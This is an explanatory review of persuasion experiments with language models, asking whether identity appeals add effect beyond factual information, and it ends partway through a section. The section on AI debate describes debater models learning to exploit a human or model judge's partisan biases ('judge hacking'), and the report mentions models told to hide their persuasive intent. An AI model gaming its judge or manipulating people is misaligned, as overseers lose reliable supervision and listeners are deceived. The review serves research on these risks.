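# Whether identity appeals add persuasive power beyond information in language model persuasion experiments

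## What is an identity appeal, and how could its effect be told apart from that of information?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can change people's political opinions in a conversation of a few minutes. Political scientists and AI researchers have measured this in randomized experiments, some with tens of thousands of participants, and much of their work is about what makes the models persuasive. One possible explanation is information, meaning claims about the issue itself, such as what a policy costs, whom it affects, or what happened where a government tried it. "The tax would raise $100 billion a year" is an example. Another possible explanation is the identity appeal, which is any attempt to persuade by invoking a group the listener belongs to or the listener's sense of who they are, as in "People like us support the tax." Researchers attribute most of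 the opinion change in the largest experiments to information, but they mostly did not design those experiments to separate its effect from that of identity appeals.

An identity appeal can be honest. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which uses deception to bypass that scrutiny. By this definition, a chatbot is persuading if it truthfully tells a listener that their party backs a bill, but manipulating if it claims to have voted for that party for thirty years.

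### AI debate and its judge

The difference between identity appeals and information matters for AI safety because of AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two models receive the same question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and then a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards the winner. Irving and colleagues assume that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so they hope honest argument will win. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation, and one model answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate narrows until it reaches a statement the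 judge can assess, so the judge doesn't have to consider everything relevant to the question.

Debate works best when it ends in a claim the judge can check. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) lists, among the questions debate might handle, the solution of a system of algebraic equations and which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial. A judge can check a solution to the equations by substituting the numbers. A debate about immigration may narrow to how much weight to give the wages of current residents against the welfare of newcomers, which can't be settled by facts alone. The judge then has to decide based on their own commitments, which tend to vary with party. A debater that can guess the judge's party could phrase its answer the way that party talks. If the phrasing wins more often, training will reinforce it, even if nobody intended that.

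Irving and colleagues had a similar worry about belief bias, people's tendency to evaluate arguments by what they already believe instead of by their logic. They thought skilled debaters would likely learn strategies to influence this bias, which would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and hurt otherwise. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) addresses the exploitation of a judge's biases, now called judge hacking. Debate made the study's human judges more accurate, but on scientific and technological questions with a true answer and a false one, where party identity has little relevance.

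The judge may also be a model, which has no party membership but can still be given identity arguments. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which one model tried to change another's mind on moral dilemmas and safety questions, using information, social norms, values, empathy or cues from elites. Information changed GPT-5's stated belief in 72.7 percent of cases, and elite cues did so in 64.4 percent. Elite cues were more effective than information on DeepSeek V3.1, at 42.2 percent compared with 37.8 percent. So results may not carry over from human listeners to model judges, or from one model judge to another.

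### How a persuasion experiment works

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest example of the standard design. Its three studies covered 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with statements about one issue on a scale from 0 to 100, briefly explained the rating in writing, and was then randomly assigned to a treatment or control group. The treatment group talked with a model instructed to move them toward a set position. These conversations had to last at least two turns and could last up to ten, with an average of seven turns and nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the same statements again.

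The persuasive effect is the treatment group's average opinion after the conversation minus the control group's. If the first group ends at 60 and the second at 50, the effect is 10 percentage points. With enough people, random assignment makes the two groups start out alike in party, age, stubbornness and everything else, so a gap at the end must come from the conversation. Subtracting the control group's average removes changes that would have happened anyway, such as second thoughts on meeting the same question twice. Everyone may have moved by 10 points, or half of them by 20, so an effect of 10 points does not mean that 10 percent of people switched sides.

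Control groups differ between studies. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), the control group talked with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic, so subtracting its result from the treatment group's also removes any effect of just chatting with an AI.

Researchers can randomize further within the treatment group. The *Levers* experiments also randomized which model a person talked to, whether the model had data about that person, and which of eight persuasion strategies its instructions described. Some versions had extra post-training, which developers use to shape a model's behavior after its initial training on text. Others used a reward model, a second model trained to score candidate replies, here by how much each would probably shift the listener's opinion. The researchers then counted the fact-checkable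 claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density.

A design like this allows several comparisons. Comparing the average for people whose model was instructed to stress social norms with the control group's average measures the effect of the whole conversation, including its facts. Comparing it with the average for people whose model was instructed only to be persuasive measures the effect of the norms instruction. This second comparison is closer to measuring the effect of an identity appeal, but the instruction may also have changed everything else the model wrote.

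### Kinds of identity appeal

Researchers have studied quite different things under the name "identity". The invented examples below all argue for a national carbon tax to a listener who votes Republican. The last column lists what someone could check.

| Appeal | Example | What someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Party cue | "Republican leaders in Congress support the carbon tax." | The leaders' position |
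| Claimed shared membership | "I'm a lifelong Republican, and I support this tax." | The speaker's history (false if the speaker is a model) |
| Partisan wording without a label | "A carbon tax lets free enterprise cut pollution without some Washington bureaucrat writing the rules." | A little, about how the tax works |
| Moral reframing | "Taxing carbon is how we keep faith with the country our grandparents handed down." | Nothing |
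| Social-norm appeal | "Most people in your county already favor the carbon tax." | The share of supporters |
| Tailoring to personal data | "You said fuel bills worry you, and a household like yours would get back more in rebates than it paid." | The rebate arithmetic |
| Identity labeling | "You are someone who acts on their values, so sign the petition for the tax." | Nothing a stranger could look up |
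| Casting the opponent as an outsider | "The people telling you to oppose this tax have never cared about towns like yours." | The opponents' record, loosely |

Claimed membership and partisan wording are forms of in-group signaling, in which the speaker shows, openly or through word choice, that it belongs to or sides with the listener's group. A party cue does not require such signaling, because a neutral reporter can deliver one.

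Party cues are the identity appeal that researchers have studied longest. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) summarizes this research as showing that people judge the same policy differently once it carries a party label, that the opposing party's cues move them even more than their own party's, and that a cue can override a person's stated ideology. However, people who have information about the policy give it at least as much weight as the cue. A study that keeps party labels out of its messages therefore doesn't test the identity appeal with the best evidence.

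In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 adopt the language and beliefs of a party without any overt party cue, a technique they call partisan role-play. They expected it to work partly because people listen more readily to those who seem similar to themselves, and partly through moral reframing, so the technique combines two rows of the table. Participants identified the model's intended party only 46 percent of the time, so the identity signal was weak, and the study provides little evidence about what an open claim of membership would do.

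Tailoring is hard to place in the table because it can include identity appeals but doesn't have to. In the *Levers* experiments, the models received a person's initial rating and written explanation, and in some versions their age, ideology and party too. A model with that data might bring up the person's party, or it might just answer their worry about fuel bills, which is not an identity appeal. The measured effect of tailoring is therefore the effect of whatever the models did with the data.

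Identity labeling is meant to change what people do. Hackenburg and colleagues included it among eight strategies for getting people to sign real petitions. Someone asked to sign may already agree and only need a reason to act.

The appeal in the last row of the table works by making another speaker less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, warned some Americans that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed toward the opposing party. Participants then talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. The strongest version of the warning cut the model's persuasive effect by 28 percent compared with no warning. The researchers gave the warning in that experiment, but a rival debater could give it in an AI debate.

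### The two-by-two test

A clean test would randomize information and the identity appeal separately. That makes four groups, one that gets neither, one that gets the facts, one that gets the appeal, and one that gets both. A simple equation then describes the average opinion Y in each group:

Y = a + bI + cA + d(I × A)

Here I is 1 for people who got the facts and 0 for everyone else, and A is 1 for people who got the identity appeal and 0 for everyone else. The average opinion among people who got neither is a. The facts alone add b to that average, and the appeal alone adds c. The last term applies only to people who got both, so d is the difference between the combined effect and b + c.

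Suppose the four averages come out like this (the numbers are invented):

| | No identity appeal | Identity appeal |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 50 | 53 |
| Information | 58 | 59 |

Then a = 50, b = 8 and c = 3. If the effects of the facts and the appeal simply added up, people who got both would average 61. They average 59, so d = −2. The appeal adds 3 points by itself and c + d = 1 point on top of the facts. Likewise, the facts add 8 points by themselves and b + d = 6 points on top of the appeal.

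A negative d suggests that the effects of the appeal and the information overlap, perhaps because the facts alone would have persuaded some of the listeners whom the appeal won over. If d is zero, the appeal has the same effect on informed and uninformed listeners. A positive d would mean that facts persuade more when they come from someone on the listener's own side. For AI debate, c + d matters most, since a judge will normally hear plenty of facts.

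Most studies of language models compare a fact-heavy conversation with an identity-heavy one, which in this example means comparing 58 with 53. This comparison would correctly show that information is 5 points more persuasive than identity, but it would not show whether a debater with good facts gains by adding the identity appeal.

Detecting a small effect on top of information takes a large sample. If individual answers within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers would need about 6,300 people in each of the two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 1-point difference between 58 and 59 at the usual 5 percent significance level. Estimating d with the same precision would take four times as many people overall, because it combines the errors of all four averages. Adjusting for people's starting opinions reduces these numbers, often by a lot. Still,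 if a study with a few hundred people per group finds no significant difference, that doesn't show that the appeal has no effect.

In September 2021, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand ran a four-group test with human-written messages on more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Trump or Biden. Rand and Tappin describe it in MIT IDE's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?* On each issue, participants saw their party leader's position (the cue), a message with arguments and evidence against that position, both, or neither. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the cue did not weaken the message's effect. According to the abstract of *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), the cues often moved people more than the messages did, but people combined the two as independent pieces of information. In the equation,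 c was large and d was about zero. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reproduced the main results and found that they held up under further checks.

This is strong evidence that a party cue can have an effect beyond that of information. But the messages were static, and the cue opposed their content, whereas a debater would use a cue that supports the content.

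If the message moved people equally with and without the cue, then the cue must have moved them equally with and without the message, since a single d determines both. But *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) reports two large experiments that seem to show a different pattern. Exposure to policy information weakened party cues, while effortful thinking by itself did not. One possible explanation is that the two studies supplied different sorts of information. An argument against waterboarding doesn't explain what waterboarding is, whereas a description of an obscure tariff explains the policy itself, and people without that description may use the party label to guess. If so, the size of d depends on how much the listener already knows about the policy, and a judge who has just heard a detailed debate would rely less on the label.

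### Why real studies fall short of the test

An instruction to appeal to identity can reduce the number of facts a model presents, because words about shared values take up space that evidence could have filled. In the *Levers* experiments, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 fact-checkable claims per conversation when its instructions stressed information, and fewer than 10 under other instructions. In the invented example, if an identity instruction halves the number of facts, and half the facts have half the effect, then I is 0.5, A is 1, and the result is 50 + 4 + 3 − 1 = 56. The appeal adds 2 points to the 54 that half the facts would have achieved without it, but it seems to subtract 2 points when the result is compared with the 58 for full information.

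Adjusting for the number of claims afterward only partly solves the problem, because the count depends on the listener's replies as well as the instructions. A curious listener who keeps asking questions will draw out more facts and may also be easier to persuade. A better design would give the model the same list of facts in both conditions and require it to use all of them.

Human-written messages can have a similar problem. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* reports a September 2016 experiment that used two cases against Hillary Clinton, one grounded in loyalty and the other in fairness. The loyalty version mentioned the deaths of Americans in Benghazi, and the fairness version the millions she had accepted from banks for speeches. Readers who responded more to one version may have cared about the moral value it appealed to, or about the events it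 mentioned.

A second difficulty is that an endorsement is a checkable claim, and sometimes a useful one. A voter who shares most of Republican leaders' aims, and has no time to study the carbon tax, learns something from their support for it. If the cue moves that voter by 3 points, the cause may be tribal loyalty or a sensible inference from limited evidence, and c includes both. The same problem affects counts of information density. "Most people in your county favor the tax" is a social-norm appeal, but a fact-checker could look it up, so a researcher who counts claims may classify it as information.

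Backlash against an endorser is just as ambiguous. *Endorsements vs. information*, a set of experiments on COVID-19 messaging in the United States, found that partisan endorsers often lowered people's intention to get vaccinated, while nonpartisan information often raised it and rarely polarized people. Party hostility would explain the backlash, but so would a belief that health advice is less trustworthy when a politician promotes it.

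DiGiuseppe and Robison searched their transcripts for signs of whether people told that a chatbot was biased dismissed it as a poor source or defended their party identity. People who had only dismissed it should have put less effort into the conversation. Those who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, which fits the defense of a party identity better. This evidence isn't decisive, because a person with good reason to distrust a source may also argue back. A tighter design would tell all participants who endorses the policy and vary only whether the speaker claims to belong to the listener's group. Participants would then have the same information from the endorsement, and only the in-group signal would differ.

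The third difficulty is that a dense list of facts may persuade partly by making the speaker sound like an expert. If a conversation with 25 claims lasted the average nine minutes, a new claim arrived about every twenty seconds, and few listeners can weigh evidence at that rate. Some may conclude that anyone who cites so many figures must know the subject. In that case b, the supposed effect of information, includes the effect of an impression of the speaker, which is closer to what an identity appeal supplies than to a reason about the carbon tax. Researchers could test for this by adding true facts irrelevant to the conclusion and checking whether opinions still change.

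Facts can also carry group signals. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party*, an account of the Tappin and McKay experiments, notes that some people may use policy details to make up their own minds, while others search them for signs of what their group supports. For the second kind of reader, the phrase "a market-based price on carbon" both describes how the policy works and hints at who is supposed to support it.

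## What did the largest experiment find when models argued with facts, moral values or social norms?

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) found that models changed political opinions most when told to present facts and evidence. Models told to stress what the listener's community thinks did no better than models given no particular strategy, and models told to appeal to the listener's moral values did slightly worse. These results are the largest body of evidence that identity appeals add little. But the instructions also changed how many facts the models presented, and no model was told to appeal openly to the listener's party.

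### The three studies

Hackenburg and colleagues ran their three studies between December 2024 and May 2025 and registered the plan for each in advance. They recruited adults in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Study 1 had 29,560 participants, Study 2 had 27,605 and Study 3 had 19,812. Some people took part in more than one study, so the total of 76,977 includes only 42,357 different people.

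Study 1 had two rounds of conversations. In the first, 13 models argued about ten policies, such as letting police use live facial recognition in public, or reaching net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the second round, GPT-4o alone argued about a wider set of 697 policies, which the later studies also used. Study 2 mainly tested extra persuasion training on two versions of Llama, Meta's open model. Study 3 used two versions of GPT-4o, along with GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, which were among the most advanced models of spring 2025.

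The wider set of policies came partly from YouGov polling topics and partly from GPT-4o. About 49 percent of the positions leaned toward Labour, 31 percent leaned toward the Conservatives, and the rest were neutral. The researchers used GPT-4o to remove polling topics that referred to individual people, so participants generally judged policies without a politician's name attached.

The opinion score is the average of three ratings: how much the participant supported the policy, whether they thought it would be a bad idea (reverse-scored), and whether they thought it would have good consequences. Most people in the control groups chatted with an AI about harmless topics such as dogs or digital books.

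The consent form stated that the study might involve talking with an AI, so participants had reason to suspect that they were talking to a machine. This matters for any appeal that relies on belonging to the same group. The model had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade anyone, and to strengthen the views of people who already agreed.

In the first round of Study 1, talking with GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.8 points compared with the control group, while reading a 200-word message written by the same model moved them by 6.1 points. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations in Study 1 remained.

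### The eight prompts

In most of the persuasive conversations, the researchers randomly chose one of eight prompts, the instructions a model receives before the conversation. Seven described a persuasion strategy, and the eighth, the basic prompt, only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. The last column of the table gives the average difference in final opinion between people whose model had each strategy prompt and people whose model had the basic one, pooled across the studies.

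| Prompt | What the model had to do | Points compared with the basic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with evidence and research findings, especially ones the listener probably doesn't know | +2.29 |
| Mixed strategy | Choose freely among the other six strategies | +1.37 |
| Parliamentary rhetoric | Build an advocate's case from many kinds of argument, and rebut objections | +1.26 |
| Social norms | Show that the listener's community and respected figures agree | +0.04 |
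| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 |
| Storytelling | Tell emotional stories about particular people | −0.02 |
| Moral reframing | Find out the listener's moral values, and present the policy as an expression of them | −0.78 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views and reflect them back before arguing | −1.53 |

(The paper calls the mixed strategy "mega" and parliamentary rhetoric "debate". The latter has nothing to do with AI debate. It comes from research on speeches in the House of Commons and House of Lords.)

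The social norms prompt is the closest of the eight to in-group signaling. It instructed the model to begin by "establishing shared community membership", give examples of how others in that community see the issue, "use concrete statistics about local support" where possible, and mention endorsements from "respected community or authority figures". Because the prompt combines a claim of shared membership, a social-norm appeal and an endorsement, the experiment can't isolate the effect of each.

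The moral reframing prompt instructed the model to first explore the listener's values, looking for words that suggest fairness, care or loyalty, and then to "frame issues in terms of their expressed moral values" and show that the policy upholds them. For example, one of the ten policies in Study 1 was ending tax breaks for private schools. If a listener said that everyone should play by the same rules, the model might reply that a tax break for expensive schools violates that principle.

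Some of the other prompts also allowed identity appeals. The prompt for parliamentary rhetoric listed 13 kinds of argument, including appeals to national greatness, populism, morality and public opinion, as well as cost-benefit analysis and comparisons with other countries. The mixed prompt contained the full norms and moral instructions, and the basic prompt didn't restrict which arguments the model could use. The experiment therefore compares conversations built around an identity appeal with conversations that might also contain one.

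To check whether the models followed their instructions, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 1,000 conversations from 0 to 100 on how much each strategy appeared in them. For every prompt, the strategy the model was told to use got the highest average rating. The researchers warn that no human checked these ratings, and that using one AI to evaluate another risks some circularity. The ratings also don't measure how good the norm appeals were.

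### How the prompts compared

To get the pooled differences, the researchers compared each prompt with the basic one separately in each of the two rounds of Study 1, in Study 2 and in Study 3. They adjusted for people's opinions before the conversation, then averaged the four results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Between 1.7 and 3.5 percent of participants dropped out after random assignment, but dropout did not differ significantly between prompts.

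The basic prompt, which gave the model no strategy, moved opinions by 8.34 points compared with the control group. The information prompt moved them by 10.60 points, or 27 percent more. Adding the pooled differences to the figure for the basic prompt gives about 8.4 points for social norms and 7.6 for moral reframing. Stressing norms or moral values therefore changed opinions by most of the amount that facts did, but no more than using the basic prompt.

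Nearly 10,000 conversations used the norms prompt, enough to rule out a large effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for its effect compared with the basic prompt runs from about −0.4 to +0.5 points, so telling these models to stress norms helps by about half a point at most on average, if it helps at all. For moral reframing, the interval is about −1.2 to −0.3 points, so that prompt probably made the models somewhat less persuasive than the basic prompt did.

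Information came first in three of the four sets of conversations. The exception was the first round of Study 1, where parliamentary rhetoric beat the basic prompt by 1.97 points and information beat it by 1.41, a difference small enough to be chance.

The mixed prompt did about 0.9 points worse on average than the information prompt, which is more puzzling because it included the instructions for information. A model could have matched the information prompt by following only those instructions. Apparently, either the models in these studies weren't very good at choosing the most persuasive strategy, or switching between strategies weakened all of them. A model that learns from wins and losses, as a debater would in training, would not have to choose a strategy without feedback.

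The London School of Economics, where one of the study's lead authors works, reported in *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) that information-packed arguments were the most convincing. That is correct as a ranking of the eight prompts, but it doesn't show what an identity appeal would add to the same facts, because none of the prompts asked for a fixed set of facts plus an appeal to norms. The mixed prompt came closest, but it didn't specify how much of each to use.

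### The link with the number of claims

The researchers attribute the ranking to information density. They had GPT-4o list every fact-checkable claim in 668,823 messages from the models, leaving out statements that were obvious or common knowledge. It found 466,769 claims, which counted toward information density whether or not they were true. Two professional fact-checkers did the same for 198 messages, and the average of their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87, so the automatic count seems reasonably good.

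Hackenburg and colleagues then calculated the average number of claims and the average final opinion for each prompt in each of the four sets of conversations. The correlation between the two was 0.77, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is no such relationship. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so the relationship could be very weak or almost perfect. The interval is so wide because there were only eight prompts to compare. (Their July 2025 preprint gave a correlation of 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99.)

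The estimate of the slope is more precise. Each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in final opinion (interval 0.23 to 0.38). A prompt that led a model to make ten more claims would therefore be associated with a final opinion about 3 points higher.

The researchers repeated the analysis with participants' own ratings of the statement "I feel like I learned a lot", because GPT-4o might have counted a style of writing, such as confident sentences with numbers, instead of information. The correlation with final opinion was even higher, at 0.90, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.00. This makes a simple counting error less likely to explain the result. It is weaker evidence about the role of information itself, since people who have just changed their minds may conclude that they learned something.

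The link between the number of claims and persuasion also extends beyond the prompts. The researchers treated each combination of study, model, training, prompt and use of personal data as a separate condition, and some conditions were much more persuasive than others. They predicted the number of claims in each condition and used that prediction to account for people's final opinions. The predicted number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions, and 75 percent among models with their developers' own post-training.

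These percentages describe why some conditions worked better than others, not how much of the opinion change came from facts. If every model had made the same identity appeal in every conversation, with equal effect, the appeal would have contributed nothing to the variation, however much it changed people's minds. The remaining 56 percent could reflect clearer writing, better rebuttals, or anything else that varied between conditions, so it doesn't measure the effect of identity appeals either.

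### Social norms at a similar number of claims

In Study 3, conversations about norms contained plenty of facts, so a shortage of facts doesn't explain why they did badly. The first two columns of numbers below are averages that Hackenburg and colleagues published. The last two columns and the comparisons that follow are calculations from those averages, not results from the paper. The expected opinion comes from the line the researchers fitted to all their prompt averages. For Study 3, that line is 68.68 + 0.30 × the number of claims.

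| Prompt in Study 3 | Claims per conversation | Average final opinion | Opinion expected from claims | Actual minus expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 21.80 | 74.50 | 75.2 | −0.7 |
| Mixed strategy | 12.39 | 73.55 | 72.4 | +1.2 |
| Parliamentary rhetoric | 12.77 | 72.84 | 72.5 | +0.3 |
| Basic | 4.33 | 71.68 | 70.0 | +1.7 |
| Storytelling | 6.90 | 70.88 | 70.8 | +0.1 |
| Social norms | 11.95 | 70.77 | 72.3 | −1.5 |
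| Deep canvassing | 2.36 | 68.22 | 69.4 | −1.2 |
| Moral reframing | 2.09 | 69.86 | 69.3 | +0.6 |

Models with the norms prompt made 11.95 claims per conversation, almost as many as models with the mixed prompt (12.39) or the parliamentary rhetoric prompt (12.77). But people in the norms group ended up 2.8 points lower than those in the mixed group and 2.1 points lower than those in the rhetoric group. The differences in the number of claims would account for only 0.1 and 0.2 points of these gaps. Each gap has a margin of error of about 0.9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain either.

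The norms prompt compares even less favorably with the basic prompt. It led to 7.6 more claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each should have raised the final opinion by 2.3 points. Instead, the final opinion was 0.9 points lower, 3.2 points below what the number of claims predicts.

The gaps were largest in Study 3, but the norms prompt also scored 0.4 to 1.4 points below the mixed prompt and parliamentary rhetoric in Study 2 and both rounds of Study 1. In those studies, it produced somewhat fewer claims than either.

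The norm appeal itself may have put people off, since a chatbot that starts by establishing "shared community membership" with someone who suspects it's a chatbot could easily seem fake. But this is uncertain, because the researchers randomized the prompts, not the number of claims, and two conversations with 12 claims each can contain very different claims.

Suppose a model is arguing for high-speed rail. It could say that a similar line cut the journey between two cities by an hour, or that 62 percent of people in the region support the project (both invented). Each counts as one claim, but the first gives a reason to want the railway, while the second only reports that other people want it. A listener who cares about journey times learns much less from the second, even if they don't dislike the people it describes. If the norms conversations were full of claims like the second, they were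 less informative than the count suggests, and their shortfall in persuasion doesn't show that the group appeal backfired.

The models were also poorly equipped to make good norm appeals. Some received personal data about the listener, including age, education and party, but not where the listener lived. Unless the listener mentioned their location, a model told to use statistics about local support had to be vague, guess, or make something up. Norm appeals might be more persuasive if they cited a real poll of the listener's town.

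The prompt for parliamentary rhetoric also told the model to rebut the listener's counterarguments, and the norms prompt did not. Some of the 2.1-point gap may therefore come from unanswered objections rather than from the appeal to norms.

Sorting the claims by type would help to separate these explanations. If norms conversations still did worse than others with the same number of claims about the policy's effects, the appeal itself would look like the problem. The published counts aren't broken down this way, and the researchers have kept the transcripts private to protect participants. The averages do show that these norm appeals were a poor use of space. In AI debate, where each statement has a length limit, a debater who used its words this way would probably lose to one who argued about the policy.

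### Moral reframing and its missing facts

Moral reframing has a different problem, because those conversations contained very few facts. In Study 3, models prompted to use it made 2.09 claims per conversation, compared with 4.33 for the basic prompt, and the average final opinion was 69.86, versus 71.68 with the basic prompt. At 0.30 points per claim, the 2.24 missing claims account for about 0.7 points of the 1.8-point difference, leaving about 1.1 points unexplained.

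The unexplained part of moral reframing's shortfall appears only in comparison with the basic prompt. In the table, moral reframing is 0.6 points above what its number of claims predicts, but the basic prompt exceeds its own prediction by more than any other prompt does. So a model given no strategy did something persuasive that the count of claims misses, and a model told to use moral reframing did less of it. That something may be ordinary argument. For example, "If the fine is small, rich drivers will just pay it" is a reason to support a larger fine, but it contains little that a fact-checker could look up.

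The value of a claim may also depend on how many claims came before it. Going from the mixed prompt to the information prompt in Study 3 added 9.4 claims but less than 1 point, or about 0.1 points per claim. If later claims are worth less than 0.30 points, the first few may be worth more. They would have to be worth about 0.8 points each to explain the whole shortfall of moral reframing. That seems like a lot, but eight averages are too few to rule it out.

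The model also had to learn the listener's values before it could appeal to them, which probably affected the result. People wrote about six messages per conversation under this prompt in Study 3, so even one or two exchanges about values would take up a good part of the conversation. Conversations using deep canvassing, which also began with questions, had similarly few claims and the lowest final opinion. The result for moral reframing therefore partly reflects the effect of asking questions first. A model that already knew someone's values could start with a moral argument and spend the rest of the conversation on facts, but no prompt in this experiment tested that directly.

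Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the psychological strategies were less effective as these models used them, which doesn't mean they are less effective in general. People may see an AI as less empathetic than a human, for example, which would particularly weaken storytelling and deep canvassing. The same could be true of moral appeals, since a listener may not care what a chatbot says about loyalty.

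### No party cue, and only British participants

The experiment found that appeals to a vague community were weak, but it did not test open party cues. None of the prompts told a model to name a party, claim to support one, or report what a party's leaders thought. The closest instruction was to cite endorsements from authority figures. Some models were given personal data that included the listener's party, and they could have mentioned it when stressing norms. But the researchers did not randomize party cues, so the average for the norms prompt provides almost no evidence about their effect. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand did test party cues, and found that telling Americans where their party's leader stood often moved them more than an argument did.

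The participants were also all in the United Kingdom and were not a representative sample of its population. When the researchers reweighted their main analysis of the models to match the census on age, sex and education, the results barely changed. This makes it less likely that the findings depend on the kind of person who joins Prolific, but it can't show how people in other countries would react. The questionnaire named five parties (Conservative, Labour, Green, Liberal Democrat and Reform UK). A model trying to sound like a supporter of the listener's party would have had more parties to choose from than in the United States, where a guess between two parties is right half the time.

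## Is it the facts themselves that persuade?

In three experiments on elections and conspiracy theories, barring a model from using facts reduced its persuasive effect by more than half. This is stronger evidence than the link between claims and persuasion across the eight prompts, because the researchers deliberately removed the facts. But the bans may also have removed reasoning, and other experiments suggest that false claims persuade about as well as true ones. People may be weighing what the claims say or trusting a speaker who seems knowledgeable.

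### Conversations without facts

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had models argue for candidates in three national elections. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that in the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. More than 2,000 people took part. Effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where the researchers also tested models instructed not to use facts and evidence.

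In the Canadian experiment, 1,530 participants each talked with a model that backed either Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, then rated their preference between the two from 0 to 100. This comparison had no neutral control group, so the effect is the gap between people whose model backed Poilievre and people whose model backed Carney, which combines persuasion in both directions. The gap was 10.0 points when the model could use facts and 5.9 points smaller when it couldn't (95 percent interval 2.5 to 9.3). In Poland, with 2,118 participants, the gap was 9.9 points when the model could use facts and 7.7 points smaller when it couldn't (3.7 to 11.8).

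The results for voting intentions were less clear. In Canada, the ban greatly weakened the models' effect on intentions to vote for Poilievre, but the difference it made for Carney could have been due to chance. In Poland, it made no significant difference to intended votes. Voting intention is a cruder measure, since someone can warm to a candidate by 10 points and still plan to vote for someone else.

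*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested whether a language model could weaken belief in conspiracy theories without using facts. American adults described a theory they believed, and the model tried to lower their belief in it. In the first experiment, with 1,290 people, ordinary GPT-4 lowered average belief by about 11 points, from 80.5 to 69.6 on a 100-point scale. A version told to persuade without evidence, counterargument or reasoning lowered it by 3.8 points.

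| Experiment | Effect with facts | Effect without facts | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian election | 10.0 | 4.2 | 41% |
| Polish election | 9.9 | 2.2 | 22% |
| Conspiracy theories | 10.9 | 3.8 | 35% |

The last row shows the fall in belief from before the conversation to after it, because that experiment had no control group. In a second experiment, belief still fell by 1.4 points among people who chatted with a model about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. The true effect without facts may therefore be smaller than 3.8 points.

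The elections are a useful test because voters usually know each candidate's party. The ban didn't remove that knowledge, yet most of the effect disappeared. But nobody told the models to appeal to the voter's own party instead, so the experiments don't show how much of the lost effect such an appeal would have restored. In the four-group equation, they suggest that *b*, the effect of information, is large, but they don't measure *c* + *d*, what an identity appeal adds to that.

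*Just the Facts* comes a little closer to measuring *c* + *d*. Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the model's opening messages for 16 persuasion strategies in five families. One family, rapport and common ground, includes validating the listener and finding shared values. The version without facts scored as high on this family as the ordinary version. It also told more stories, and 91 percent of its opening messages asked the believer to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. These appeals did not make up for the missing evidence.

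Another version had instructions to inform people rather than persuade them. It kept nearly all the evidence but scored much lower on rapport, and it lowered belief by 11.6 points, about as much as the ordinary version. The drop in rapport therefore made no detectable difference to persuasion, whereas removing the evidence reduced the effect by about two-thirds. But the comparison is imprecise. The 95 percent interval runs from the informing version doing 3.7 points worse than the ordinary one to doing 4.9 points better, so rapport might still add a few points to the effect of the facts. Finding shared values with a conspiracy believer is also a much milder appeal than claiming to belong to their party.

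The ban also removed more than facts. Costello and colleagues point out that specific facts, citations and precision all disappeared together, and their instructions ruled out reasoning as well. For example, "Thousands of people would have had to keep the secret for fifty years" argues against a faked moon landing mostly by logic. The experiment therefore shows that evidence and argument together produce most of the persuasive effect, but not how much each contributes.

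### How many facts does it take?

If each fact persuades a little, cutting the number of facts should make a model proportionally less persuasive. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly, for example by giving one group five claims from a fixed list and another group twenty. Two experiments came close, but their results suggest different answers.

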